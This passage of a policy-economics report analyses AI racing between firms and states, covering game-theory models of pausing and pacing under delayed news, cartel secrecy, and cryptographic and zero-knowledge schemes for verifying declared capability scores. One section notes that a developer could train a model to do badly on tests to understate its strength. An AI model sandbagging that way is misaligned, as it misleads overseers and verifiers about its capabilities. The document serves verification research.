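If stopping first is worth less than racing for ever, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. This happens when

ω < rα / (λ − α + β)

In the example, that means an average delay of more than 15 years. But a random delay with a long average still has some chance of being short, and most of the value of stopping first comes from that chance. With a fixed delay, the limit is only 2.3 years.

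Both limits are high because the example assumes a very dangerous race. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, so it is worth waiting for even a slow response from the rival. With a hazard of 0.51 a year and a discount rate of 50% a year, the limit on the average random delay falls from 15 years to about one. Beyond the limit, both firms can still stop, because equilibria in which they do so remain alongside the one in which they race forever.

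With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the firms may go too far first, because each would like to stop second. The firm that holds out earns extra profit until it learns that its rival has stopped. This profit is worth roughly (α + β)/(rω), or 7.5/ω in the example. Each firm loses (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5, for every year that both race. In the example, the extra profit therefore offsets the loss from about 1/ω years of racing, which is one average delay. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that the expected overshoot is at most of order 1/ω, so once news is fast, halving the delay roughly halves the limit on the overshoot.

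The proven limit on the expected overshoot is loose. In the example, it applies only when the average delay is shorter than about 20 days, and for a delay of one week it is five months.

### When faster news makes things worse

So far each firm has known its rival would stop if given a good reason. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. They measure trust as the probability that the rival is rational divided by the probability that it is not.

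The firms can now stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Either way, using the numbers above, a firm that stops beside a crazy rival loses 0.44 compared with racing on. It will take that risk only if trust times the benefit is at least as large.

If the firms have agreed on a date to stop, each is tempted to keep racing past it until it has proof that the other has stopped. The firm runs the risk of disaster while it waits, so it loses more when news is slow. If its rival is rational, a firm that waits for proof loses 5.9 with an average delay of four years, but only 1.1 with a delay of three months. Fast news therefore encourages both firms to wait for proof before stopping. It also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner, but this second effect may come too late to help.

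The table assumes odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, which is about an 8% chance. A stop requires at least one of the two middle columns to reach 0.44.

| Average delay | Trust × cost of waiting for proof | Trust × gain from going first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.53 | 0.09 | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.32 | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
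| 3 months | 0.10 | 0.58 | Two rational firms race for ever with a probability of at most 56% |

Shortening the delay in news from four years to one removes the firms' only way to stop racing, which is to stop on an agreed date. Shortening it further creates another way, in which one firm stops first. In this example, this gap occurs only when each firm thinks there is a 7% to 12% chance that the other is rational. If they think the chance is higher, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed date stops working. If they think it is below about 5%, they race however fast the news travels.

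The finding is a reason against moderate improvements in transparency between deeply suspicious states, particularly if they plan to pause on an agreed date. It only weakly supports a long delay, because with a four-year delay the endless race is also an equilibrium, and the model gives no reason to expect the better outcome instead.

### Pacing, and what a secret lead is worth

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can only race or stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, and the chance of disaster at any moment may grow with the gap.

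The paper compares a racing profile, in which both firms always go at speed 1, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, the firms advance together at speed g when they are level with each other and with safety. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it. If both firms are far beyond the safety line, they race even under this profile, because waiting for safety would take too long.

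Profit is again e^(αx − βy). If the hazard beyond the line is a constant λ, the values from a level start are

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) for pacing

R = 1 / (r − α + β + λ) for racing

Pacing is better for both firms when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below that, the danger is too small to deter them from racing. Above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between the cutoffs, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. For a hazard that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give the same value of racing.

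The model then adds a fixed lag L during which each firm's internal capability is hidden from its rival. A new capability produces profit and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only when the firm deploys it. Each firm paces until it discovers a breach, and races from then on.

Consider a firm that secretly switches to speed 1. For a period L its rival continues at speed g, so the cheat gains (1 − g)L in capability. When the rival finds out, it can match the cheat's speed but cannot exceed it, so the lead lasts until disaster strikes. The value of cheating is

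B(L) = ∫₀^L e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the open race that follows. The factor e^(β(1 − g)L) is the extra profit from the lasting lead, which grows with the lag. Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated after racing for time s.

When the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain pacing if and only if

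L ≤ L*, where B(L*) = P

The rivals can sustain pacing however long the lag is if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α. Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain it, however short the lag.

With a constant hazard, the integrals reduce to

B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−aL)

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Since b is larger than a, B rises steadily with L. With no lag, cheating is worth 1/b, the same as open racing. With a very long lag it approaches 1/a, because the rival never responds in any time that matters.

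Take an invented case in which full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 20% a year (α = 0.2) and its rival's progress lowers it by 10% (β = 0.1). Safety advances at half the top speed (g = 0.5), the discount rate is 30% a year and the hazard is 0.075 a year. Pacing is worth 4.00. Cheating is worth 3.64 with no lag, 3.68 with three months, 3.80 with a year and 4.18 with five years. The two are equal at

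L* = ln(1/0.55) / 0.225 ≈ 2.7 years

A cheater that stayed hidden for that long would be ahead by 1.3 years of full-speed work, and its profit would be about 14% higher than if its rival had also raced from the start.

The longest workable lag is very sensitive to the hazard, as the table shows for the same firms.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
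| 0.055 | 5 months |
| 0.06 | 11 months |
| 0.075 | 2.7 years |
| 0.09 | 6.1 years |
| 0.10 or more | Any |

A twelve-month delay would leave pacing intact at a hazard of 0.075 but undermine it at 0.06. Nobody can measure the hazard of advanced AI that precisely, and the effect of a delay depends on how large the two sides believe the hazard to be. A short delay is safer because it works over a wider range of beliefs. Even with a short delay, the firms may race, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

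The result also applies well to late declarations. If a state used its new systems immediately and reported them after a time L, B(L) would be the same because the rival's response would still be delayed by L, but the danger would start earlier. An internal lead is also a realistic worry, since Anthropic has had stronger models that it had not released. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having evaluators such as METR work inside the company.

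### From firms to states

Both papers describe firms that maximise profit. In a footnote to each, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would probably care more than a firm about the people a disaster would kill, which Fudenberg and Koh note would make pacing easier to sustain. But a state may fear its rival's lead for reasons unrelated to profit. If it considers defeat as bad as disaster, as in the most hostile version of the static race models, the prospect of a shared catastrophe gives it little reason to stop.

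States can also restart a paused programme. The proof in *Racing to Ruin* that nobody goes past the stopping point depends on stops being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms can resume, the threat of resumption could prolong a race or enforce an earlier stop. Firms also have less reason to stop if a dangerous system remains dangerous after development ends. Stopping then avoids only the *increase* in risk, so a severe but constant hazard no longer restrains anyone.

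Delay is so harmful in these models because leads last. In an ordinary repeated game, where each round starts afresh, patient players can do as well with delayed news as with prompt news. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2013) proves this for delays with a known maximum. If news takes at most two months, the players can treat January, April and July as one game, February, May and August as a second, and March, June and September as a third. News from each round then arrives before the next round of the same game. The players only have to care more about the future, because each game's rounds are three months apart. Two states that exchanged, say, monthly access for inspectors might manage this. But a state that uses the three months to build a better AI system still has that system in the next round, so the rounds no longer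 start afresh.

### Late news can help when it is noisy

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, news of a rival is late but accurate. When news can be wrong, a longer delay may help cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's effort. It separates the effect of reporting those signs late from the effects of patience and of how often the partners can act.

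When the signs of cheating are imperfect, honest partners sometimes look like cheats. Punishing every bad sign would make partners keep punishing each other by mistake, but never punishing would reward cheating. Partners can address both problems by releasing several signs at once and punishing only when the whole batch looks bad.

Suppose that a bad sign appears in 10% of honest months and 30% of months with cheating (invented figures). Partners who judge each month separately will wrongly punish an honest partner one month in ten. If they judge three months together and punish only when all three signs are bad, they will wrongly punish an honest partner in one quarter out of a thousand. One month of cheating triples the chance of punishment, from 10% to 30% under monthly review or from 0.1% to 0.3% under quarterly review. To deter cheating equally well, the quarterly punishment must be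 100 times as harsh as the monthly one, so the expected harm from wrongful punishment is the same at each review. Because reviews happen once a quarter instead of once a month, the total expected harm falls by two-thirds.

The signs have to stay secret until the quarter ends. A partner that saw a good sign for January would know that the batch could no longer fail, and could cheat safely in February and March.

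Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, give an exact formula for a related case, in which a firm sells to a series of customers and news of its quality arrives late. If full cooperation is worth 1, the best the firm can achieve is

v = 1 − [1/(1 + E)] × G/(q/p − 1)

Here G is the gain from cutting quality, p is the chance that a careful firm produces a bad product, q is the same chance for a careless firm, and E is the expected wait for the first news, with later periods discounted. If G = 1, p = 10% and q = 30%, a firm gets 0.5 with no delay. A very patient firm gets 0.75 with a delay of one period and 0.875 with a delay of three.

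The delay should also be predictable. If news is equally likely to arrive at once or after two periods, the average delay is still one period, but the value falls from 0.75 to 0.71. But in the example from *Racing to Ruin*, an unpredictable delay was better than a fixed one of the same average length, because the firm that stopped first gained so much from any chance of early news.

Declared capability scores differ from the news in Obara and Bhaskar's model, which nobody sees before it arrives, not even the firm itself. A government that tests its own systems knows its scores long before its rival does, so it can tell when it has room to cheat. To get the full benefit of batching, the two states would need an outside body to run the tests and keep the results from both until the reporting date.

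### Cartels that hide their members' sales

Too much information can also help a cheat choose when to cheat. Companies that illegally fix prices should want to watch each other closely, but *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) notes that several European cartels took trouble not to. Members of a graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that they saw only the total. The plasterboard, copper tube and polyethylene cartels gave their figures to an intermediary, which returned only totals.

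Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of better information among cartel members. It helps them detect cheating and set the right price for current conditions, but it also shows a potential cheat where and when cheating would be most profitable. In their main case, each firm has agreed to stay out of the others' home markets. A firm notices at once if another enters its home market, and it doesn't need to know about foreign markets to set its price at home. The first two effects therefore disappear, and more information about competitors only makes the agreement harder to keep.

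One example has ten firms whose markets switch between high and low demand. If each market has a 90% chance of staying as it was, the paper's formulas show that the most a firm can gain by cheating is 10.4 if it sees only total sales and 12.7, or 21% more, if it sees every competitor's prices and sales.

The result depends on breaches being obvious. When breaches are harder to spot, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that an intermediate level of transparency can be best, and that the best level falls as market conditions become more persistent, because a cheat can still use old information. AI scores are similarly persistent, since a rival can usually estimate the current score closely by adding the trend to an old one.

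Later work supports the idea that cartels gain from selective secrecy. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) studies a real bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the members assigned to lose when it feared defection, which made the bid harder to undercut. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) finds that an intermediary maximises a cartel's profit by revealing conditions up to some level and grouping together everything above it, a policy called "upper censorship".

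A pacing agreement has a similar weakness, because a state that learns its rival's latest training run has failed also learns that this is a good time to break the agreement. A report that gave only an average, or arrived after the rival had recovered, would not reveal that opportunity. But a state that fails to detect a secret AI programme may not get the chance to retaliate, whereas a cartel that fails to detect an invasion of a member's market loses some sales and can retaliate later.

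### Scores that are both noisy and late

Declared AI scores contain errors and may also arrive late. Which result applies depends largely on how large a breach would be relative to the error.

Suppose two states agree to halve the growth of their best scores from 14 points a year to 7, and one secretly continues at 14. If each score has a typical error of 2 points, as Claude Fable 5's did, the difference between two independent scores has a typical error of 2.8. After three months, the cheating state is only 1.75 points ahead of the agreed path. A rival that raised the alarm whenever measured growth exceeded 10.5 points a year, halfway between the two rates, would be wrong 38% of the time. After a year, the cheating state is 7 points ahead, and the rival would be wrong 11% of the time.

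Reporting scores in batches makes some sense when cheating is slow. A rival that reacted to every quarterly score would start many races by mistake, and it loses little by waiting for better evidence if the few points gained by cheating are not yet dangerous. But it doesn't necessarily need late reports, because it could avoid most false alarms by receiving scores promptly and judging them once a year. Delaying the scores would also stop a cheat from timing its breach, but only if the cheat could not see its own results.

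If a secret programme instead gained 10 points in one jump, the halfway rule would be wrong only about 4% of the time. The news would be nearly as reliable as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and every month of delay would add to a lead that the rival might never close. The argument for batches also relies on very harsh punishments, which rarely fall on an honest partner but are catastrophic when they do. If the punishment is an unrestrained AI race, even a small chance of imposing it by mistake may be too high.

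The cartel results apply when a state has another reliable way to detect a breach, such as monitoring the power use of large data centres. Exact, prompt scores would then add little reassurance and could mainly help the other side plan. If the scores are the only way to detect a breach, hiding them protects a state that cheats.

An agreement could therefore treat large and small score changes differently. Each state would report at once if its best score rose more than, say, 8 points above the agreed path, and an outside tester would release the ordinary scores in yearly batches. The immediate reports would matter most for preventing a secret lead, but a state with such a lead would have the strongest reason to withhold them.

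## Cryptographic protocols for vague or late reports that can be checked

Vague and late reports make it easier for a government to lie. A government that reports a year late has a year to pick a convenient figure, and if it reports only a band, it never has to produce an exact figure. Cryptography can prevent some of this cheating. The example below again uses the country whose five best systems scored 178, 169, 166, 164 and 163 on 1 December 2026, now called State A. Its rival, State B, has a best score of 172.

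### Sealing a score and opening it later

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. State A publishes a short string that reveals nothing about its score but matches only that score. When the delay is over, State A reveals the score and the data needed to check it against the string.

The simplest protocol uses a hash function, which turns any message into a fixed-length string called a digest. The same message always gives the same digest, but nobody can feasibly recover a message from its digest or find two messages with the same digest.

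Publishing the digest of "178" alone would hide nothing. If scores run from 100 to 250 in steps of 0.1, there are only 1,501 possibilities, and B could hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. A therefore adds a secret random number r, 256 binary digits long:

digest = H(178, r)

B would now have to try about 10^77 random numbers for each possible score. The full exchange has three steps:

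1. On 1 December 2026, A picks r and publishes the digest.
2. For twelve months, A keeps both 178 and r secret.
3. On 1 December 2027, A sends them to B, which hashes them and compares the result with the published digest.

If A now claims that the score was 171, the digests will not match. A also needs a new r for every report. If it reused the old one, B could wait until A opened the first report, hash all 1,501 scores with the known r, and work out the score in every report still sealed.

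A could still publish several digests and open the most convenient one, so a treaty would have to allow only one per reporting date. A could also refuse to open its digest, and B would then know something was wrong, but a year late. A commitment stops a state from changing its score afterward, but it doesn't shorten the delay that makes restraint hard to sustain.

### The escrow for nuclear declarations

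Arms control researchers have worked out a much larger version of this for declaring North Korea's nuclear sites. American negotiators wanted a full list at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would serve as a target map if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site.

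Their scheme divides the map into 151,200 grid points, at most a little over a mile apart. North Korea would make a separate commitment for each point, including the empty ones, so that nobody could count the sites, which probably number between 100 and 200. It would then hash the commitments in pairs, hash the resulting digests in pairs, and so on until only one remained. Diplomats could bring that digest to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

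To disclose one site, North Korea would reveal the site's entry and 18 neighbouring digests, one for each level of the tree. The United States could then recompute the top digest and confirm that the entry had been in the tree from the beginning, without learning about any other site. Entries can also have layers, so that North Korea could reveal a site's location first and its number of warheads only before an inspection.

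Each commitment includes a random number from the other side, which proves that the commitment was made after that number was generated. In later periods, each signed commitment would also include a digest of the previous one, which binds the state to all its earlier ones. If the two governments trust different hash functions, they can combine the functions so that the result is secure as long as either function is.

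Inspectors still have to check that the entries are true and that none are missing. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name its coordinates. North Korea would then have to show that the site was in the escrow or accept a special inspection. That risk gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

This part of the scheme is the hardest to apply to AI. State A could put each developer's scores in such a tree and open them one at a time, but a model can move between data centres and has no coordinates for State B to name. A tree of data centres would be closer to the original scheme, because satellites can find large data centres.

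Related nuclear proposals cover warheads and missiles. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied cryptographic escrow to warhead stockpiles. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way for a state to prove that it is within a treaty's limits while keeping its warhead data confidential. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a scheme in which a state commits to a limit on its missiles and periodically lets others confirm by satellite that a random selection of silos is empty.

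### Proving that a sealed score lies in a band

A hash is awkward for calculations, so range proofs usually start from a Pedersen commitment:

C = g^v × h^r, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p

Here v is the secret value, r is a random number, and g and h are public. A toy version can use p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, with v as the number of points above 170. State A's score of 178 gives v = 8. If A picks r = 5, then 2^8 × 3^5 = 62,208. Dividing this by 23 leaves a remainder of 16, which A publishes.

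B learns nothing from this, because every whole score from 170 to 180 gives 16 for some r. A score of 177 gives 16 when r = 1, since 2^7 × 3 = 384 also leaves a remainder of 16. But A could find that second r and later open its 178 as a 177. A could not feasibly find it if the prime had several hundred digits and g and h were chosen so that A did not know how they were related.

Suppose A's score is 178 and it has declared the band from 170 to 180. It has to prove that neither its score minus 170 nor 180 minus its score is negative. These differences are 8 and 2, and B can calculate a commitment to each from A's published commitment without knowing the score.

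*A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) describes the usual method, which splits a secret number into binary digits:

1. A writes 8 as 1×8 + 0×4 + 0×2 + 0×1 and commits to each of the four digits separately.
2. For each digit b, A proves that b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1.
3. B combines the four commitments with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and checks that they match the commitment to the difference.

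A number with four binary digits lies between 0 and 15, so the first difference is not negative and the score is at least 170. The same proof for the second difference, 2, shows that the score is at most 180. If A's score were 168, the first difference would be −2. The commitment's arithmetic wraps round like a clock, at a number hundreds of digits long, so −2 becomes a number far too large to fit in four binary digits.

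Step 2 needs a zero-knowledge proof, which lets A convince B that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A commits to some fresh random numbers, B replies with a random challenge, and A sends an answer that depends on both. A has almost no chance of passing B's check unless the digit is 0 or 1, and the random numbers hide which. A hash function can supply the challenge instead of B, so A can simply publish the finished proof.

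All this takes very little data and computing time. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that with Bulletproofs, a compact type of range proof, a proof for a 64-bit number takes up 688 bytes and can be checked in 3.9 milliseconds.

The same method can also prove the size of a rise, which would be more useful for pacing. Suppose A had sealed a score of 174 in September, using v = 4 and r = 2. That commitment is 2^4 × 3^2 = 144, which leaves 6. B divides December's 16 by September's 6 and gets 18, because 6 × 18 = 108, which leaves 16. The 18 is a valid commitment to the 4-point difference, and A can prove that the sealed difference is between 0 and 5.

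*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses this technique to prove that the time between two saved versions of a text lies within set limits. Applied to AI scores, the technique would remove a serious weakness of bands, which show jumps poorly. B would learn at once that A's declared score had risen by no more than the agreed amount, and A could keep both scores sealed for years.

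### Computing an average or a gap together

B can also use Pedersen commitments to check a declared average. A seals its five scores separately, and B multiplies the five commitments to get a commitment to their total. A opens only that total, 840, so B can verify that the average is 168 and that exactly five sealed scores went into it. If the other four scores are public, B can still find the 178 by subtraction.

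Two states cannot hide their scores in a joint average at all, because each can subtract its own. With a third state, C, at 165, there is something to hide, and the three can find their total without an intermediary:

1. A picks a secret random number between 0 and 999, say 631, adds 178 and sends 809 to B.
2. B adds 172 and sends 981 to C.
3. C adds 165, drops the thousands digit and sends 146 to A.
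4. A subtracts 631, adds back 1,000 because the result is negative, and announces 515.

B learns nothing from the 809, because every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely. From the total, B learns only that the other two scores average 171.5. If all three have sealed their scores beforehand, they can also check that the sealed scores add up to 515, so A cannot announce a false total.

A and B need a different protocol to learn only whether their scores differ by more than an agreed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 points and State A scored 178. A lists an answer for every score B might have, with "no" for scores from 168 to 188 and "yes" for all others. B, which scored 172, must read the answer for 172 without seeing the others, and A must not find out which answer B read.

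*Oblivious transfer* lets B read one line of A's list without A learning which one. For a list of two lines, A sends B a random number, and B replies with two public keys, which are numbers anyone can use to encrypt a message. The keys must combine to A's number, so once B has made one key whose messages it can decrypt, the other key is fixed and B cannot decrypt messages encrypted with it. A encrypts one line with each key and cannot tell which line B can read. Longer lists need several rounds of this exchange.

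B reads "no" and learns that A's score is between 162 and 182. This band is wide, but it is centred on B's own score, so B can tell whether the gap is too large, which an ordinary band may not show.

### What repeated queries leak

A single yes-or-no answer about whether A's score is above a limit reveals little, but B can work out the exact score from a few answers if it can choose a new limit each time. For example, if B initially knows only that the score is a whole number from 160 to 191, five answers are enough, because there are 32 possible scores and each answer can rule out half of those left.

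| B asks whether A leads by at least | Answer | A's possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Yes | 176 to 191 |
| 12 points | No | 176 to 183 |
| 8 points | No | 176 to 179 |
| 6 points | Yes | 178 or 179 |
| 7 points | No | 178 |

Five questions are enough for 32 possible scores, and nine would be enough if scores had one decimal place.

Even with a fixed limit, B could work out the other state's score by lying about its own. If the limit were 10 points, B could enter 167 and get "yes", then enter 168 and get "no". The other state's score would have to be 178 to fit both answers. Both states would therefore have to prove that they had entered their sealed scores, and the agreement would have to fix the dates of the queries. Even then, if the answer changed from "no" to "yes" between two monthly queries, B would learn that the gap had only just passed 10 points.

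One side also gets the answer first and could stop before the other gets it. The states could run the protocol in both directions, but the second run would still depend on the willing cooperation of the state that already had the answer.

### Proving that a particular model earned the score

The protocols so far prove things about a sealed number, which A might have made up. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, show how to tie a number to a model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly. Their procedure has four steps:

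1. The developer publishes a digest of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.
2. It runs the model on the test in the normal way.
3. For each question, it proves that weights with this digest turn the question into the recorded answer.
4. A final proof checks the others, compares the answers with the correct ones and reveals only the overall accuracy.

A developer can skip the last step and publish all the answers with their proofs. This takes less computation, but a rival could use the answers to train a copy of the model. If states froze the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, they could also extend the last step to calculate an ECI score and prove that it lay within a band, though nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

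Proofs used to take too much time and storage to be practical for any serious model. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds for a proof about a tiny network with 3,600 parameters (individual weights) and 46 minutes for one about a language model with 250,000. The second proof required a 219-gigabyte file. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. zkLLM, a system from the same year as their work, took 388 seconds for one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

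Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and suggests in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that it could help verify that developers comply with pacing rules. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a common AI chip. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests.

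Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system for models of about 32 billion parameters.

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per run | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, in batches | 17 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

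Proving with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, but a government could easily supply that for a short test. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that proving a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens takes less than four minutes. At that rate, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 2.6 hours on a single chip.

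The tests that separate the best models are much longer than FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request. An agent may use a million tokens on one task. By default, FlashProve's proof covers only the single most likely next token. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, which is how models usually choose among likely tokens, and that it would accept a reply that someone had cut short.

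Sable covers whole replies, including the sampling and the point where the model stops, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Neither system can yet prove long answers while keeping the model secret, which rival states would need. Tests that involve running code add another difficulty, because the proof would also have to cover the code's execution.

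Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because the results of ordinary calculations on AI chips can vary slightly between runs. Sable's version of one model produces the same next token as the original 86% of the time. On two standard benchmarks, its versions of two other models score within 1.7 points of the originals. A state declaring a score would have to say that it belonged to the converted model.

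*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster check, which takes 12 milliseconds and opens only the calculations along one path through the network. The check also reveals some of the weights, so a state with a secret model would probably refuse it.

### Proving "at least" and proving "at most"

Such a proof shows that State A has a model that scored *at least* 178 on the chosen test. State B mostly wants to know that A has nothing stronger, and no evaluation proof can show that. A could run the protocol on its second-best system, seal a score of 169, and correctly prove that a committed model had earned it. The proof would also be valid if A ran its best system with poor instructions or too little reasoning time, or trained it to do badly on tests.

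The tools are therefore more useful to a state that wants to show strength than to one that wants to show restraint. Even a high score may be misleading, because a developer can train a model specifically for the benchmark, as South and colleagues warn. State B could reduce that risk by sending new questions only after State A had committed to its weights. A would then see the questions, so B would need new ones for each test. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on methods that keep a user's input private from the company running the model. Such methods might one day let B keep its questions secret from A.

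Committing to more than the score would help inspectors detect weak testing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes that developers commit to every saved version of a model, along with the software and techniques used to get the best results from it. They would give these commitments to an independent body without revealing the contents. If A had committed to its weights in December 2026, inspectors could test the same model a year later with better methods and see whether its score of 178 reflected an honest effort. That would deter cheating only if A expected to have to hand over the model.

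B can't rule out a stronger model that A never declared unless it knows what A's chips are doing. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports interest in proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor can tell whether it is the one that evaluators tested. A could be required to provide such proofs for every large data centre, and would then have to run any undeclared model on undeclared chips. B would have to look for those chips using satellites, power records and inspectors.

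## Experiments and market data on rivals who see each other's results

A state can verify a rival's report and still react to it badly. Nobody has measured how governments react to each other's AI scores, but economists have measured how firms react to each other's prices, output and profits. Their studies cover exact, averaged, noisy, capped and delayed figures.

Two firms that both keep prices high earn more than two that undercut each other, but each would earn most by undercutting while the other held back. Two states in an AI race are in a similar position if both would be safer going slowly and each is tempted to pull ahead. Restraint between firms harms their customers, so economists call it collusion and governments try to prevent it, but restraint between racing states is the aim of arms control. If publishing a figure makes firms compete harder, that is good for shoppers, but it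 suggests that publishing capability scores could intensify an AI race.

### Exact figures and averages in the laboratory

For *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) recruited 96 people at Humboldt University in Berlin, about half of them students of economics or business. Each player ran a simulated firm in a market of four for 40 rounds and was paid in proportion to the firm's profit. In 12 markets the players chose how much to produce, and in the other 12 they chose a price.

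After each round, half of the players learned only their own profit and the average choice of the other three firms. The rest also saw what each rival had chosen and earned. Every player had a calculator that showed the most profitable choice for any average of the others' choices, so players didn't need the extra figures to play well.

In the production markets, each unit cost 2 to make, and a firm's price depended on its own output q and the combined output Q of its three rivals:

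price = 300 − q − (2/3)Q

The table compares three theoretical outcomes with the averages over the last 20 rounds. The observed profits are calculated from average output and price.

| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: full restraint | 49.7 | 151.0 | 7,400 |
| Theory: each firm makes its best reply to the others | 74.5 | 76.5 | 5,550 |
| Theory: firms copy whoever earned most | 89.4 | 31.8 | 2,664 |
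| Observed: players saw averages | 74.7 | 76.3 | About 5,550 |
| Observed: players saw individual results | 83.4 | 52.2 | About 4,190 |

Players who saw averages ended up almost exactly at the best-reply outcome. Those who saw individual results produced 12% more and earned about a quarter less. All six markets with individual results had higher output than any of the six with averages.

Imitation explains much of the difference. Suppose four firms each produce 74.5 units and earn 5,550, and then one raises its output to 85. The extra output lowers everyone's price, so that firm's profit falls to 5,440 and its rivals' profits fall to about 5,030 each. The firm that expanded now earns more than its rivals, so it looks like the one to copy, even though it earns less than before. If the other three copy it, all four earn 3,655 each. A player who sees only the average can't tell which firm did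 best, so can't copy it.

The players' choices fit this account. When players in the production markets saw individual results, about half of their decisions came within 10% of copying the most profitable firm, and about a third came within 10% of the best reply.

The same thing could happen in an AI race. If a developer drops its precautions and gets the top score, its rivals see the score but not the extra risk, which everyone shares. Huck and colleagues also prove that firms that care only about their profit relative to the others reach the imitation outcome without copying anyone. Governments that care mainly about being ahead may therefore compete just as hard when they see only averages.

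In the markets where players chose prices, seeing individual results instead of averages made no significant difference to the prices they set. The average price was 45.2 when players saw averages and 41.3 when they saw individual results. Huck and colleagues suggest that players in these markets usually have to cut their own price to copy the leader, and that they can see at once that this will cost them money.

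Huck, Normann and Oechssler's other experiments found the same effect on output. In their 1998 working paper of the same title, four firms making identical products produced a total of 82.6 when players saw only totals and 91.6 when they saw individual results. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* found that data about rivals made markets more competitive, but data about demand and costs made them less so. The AI counterpart of demand and cost data would be shared research on how dangerous advanced systems are, from which both sides would learn about their common situation without being ranked.

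Players did not show a strong urge to copy in every experiment. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, describe their players as rather reluctant to imitate. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, studied three-firm markets and compared three ways of learning. In theory, copying the most successful firm should lead to fierce competition, following the firm that sets the best example for the group should lead to collusion, and predicting what rivals will do should lead to the best-reply outcome.

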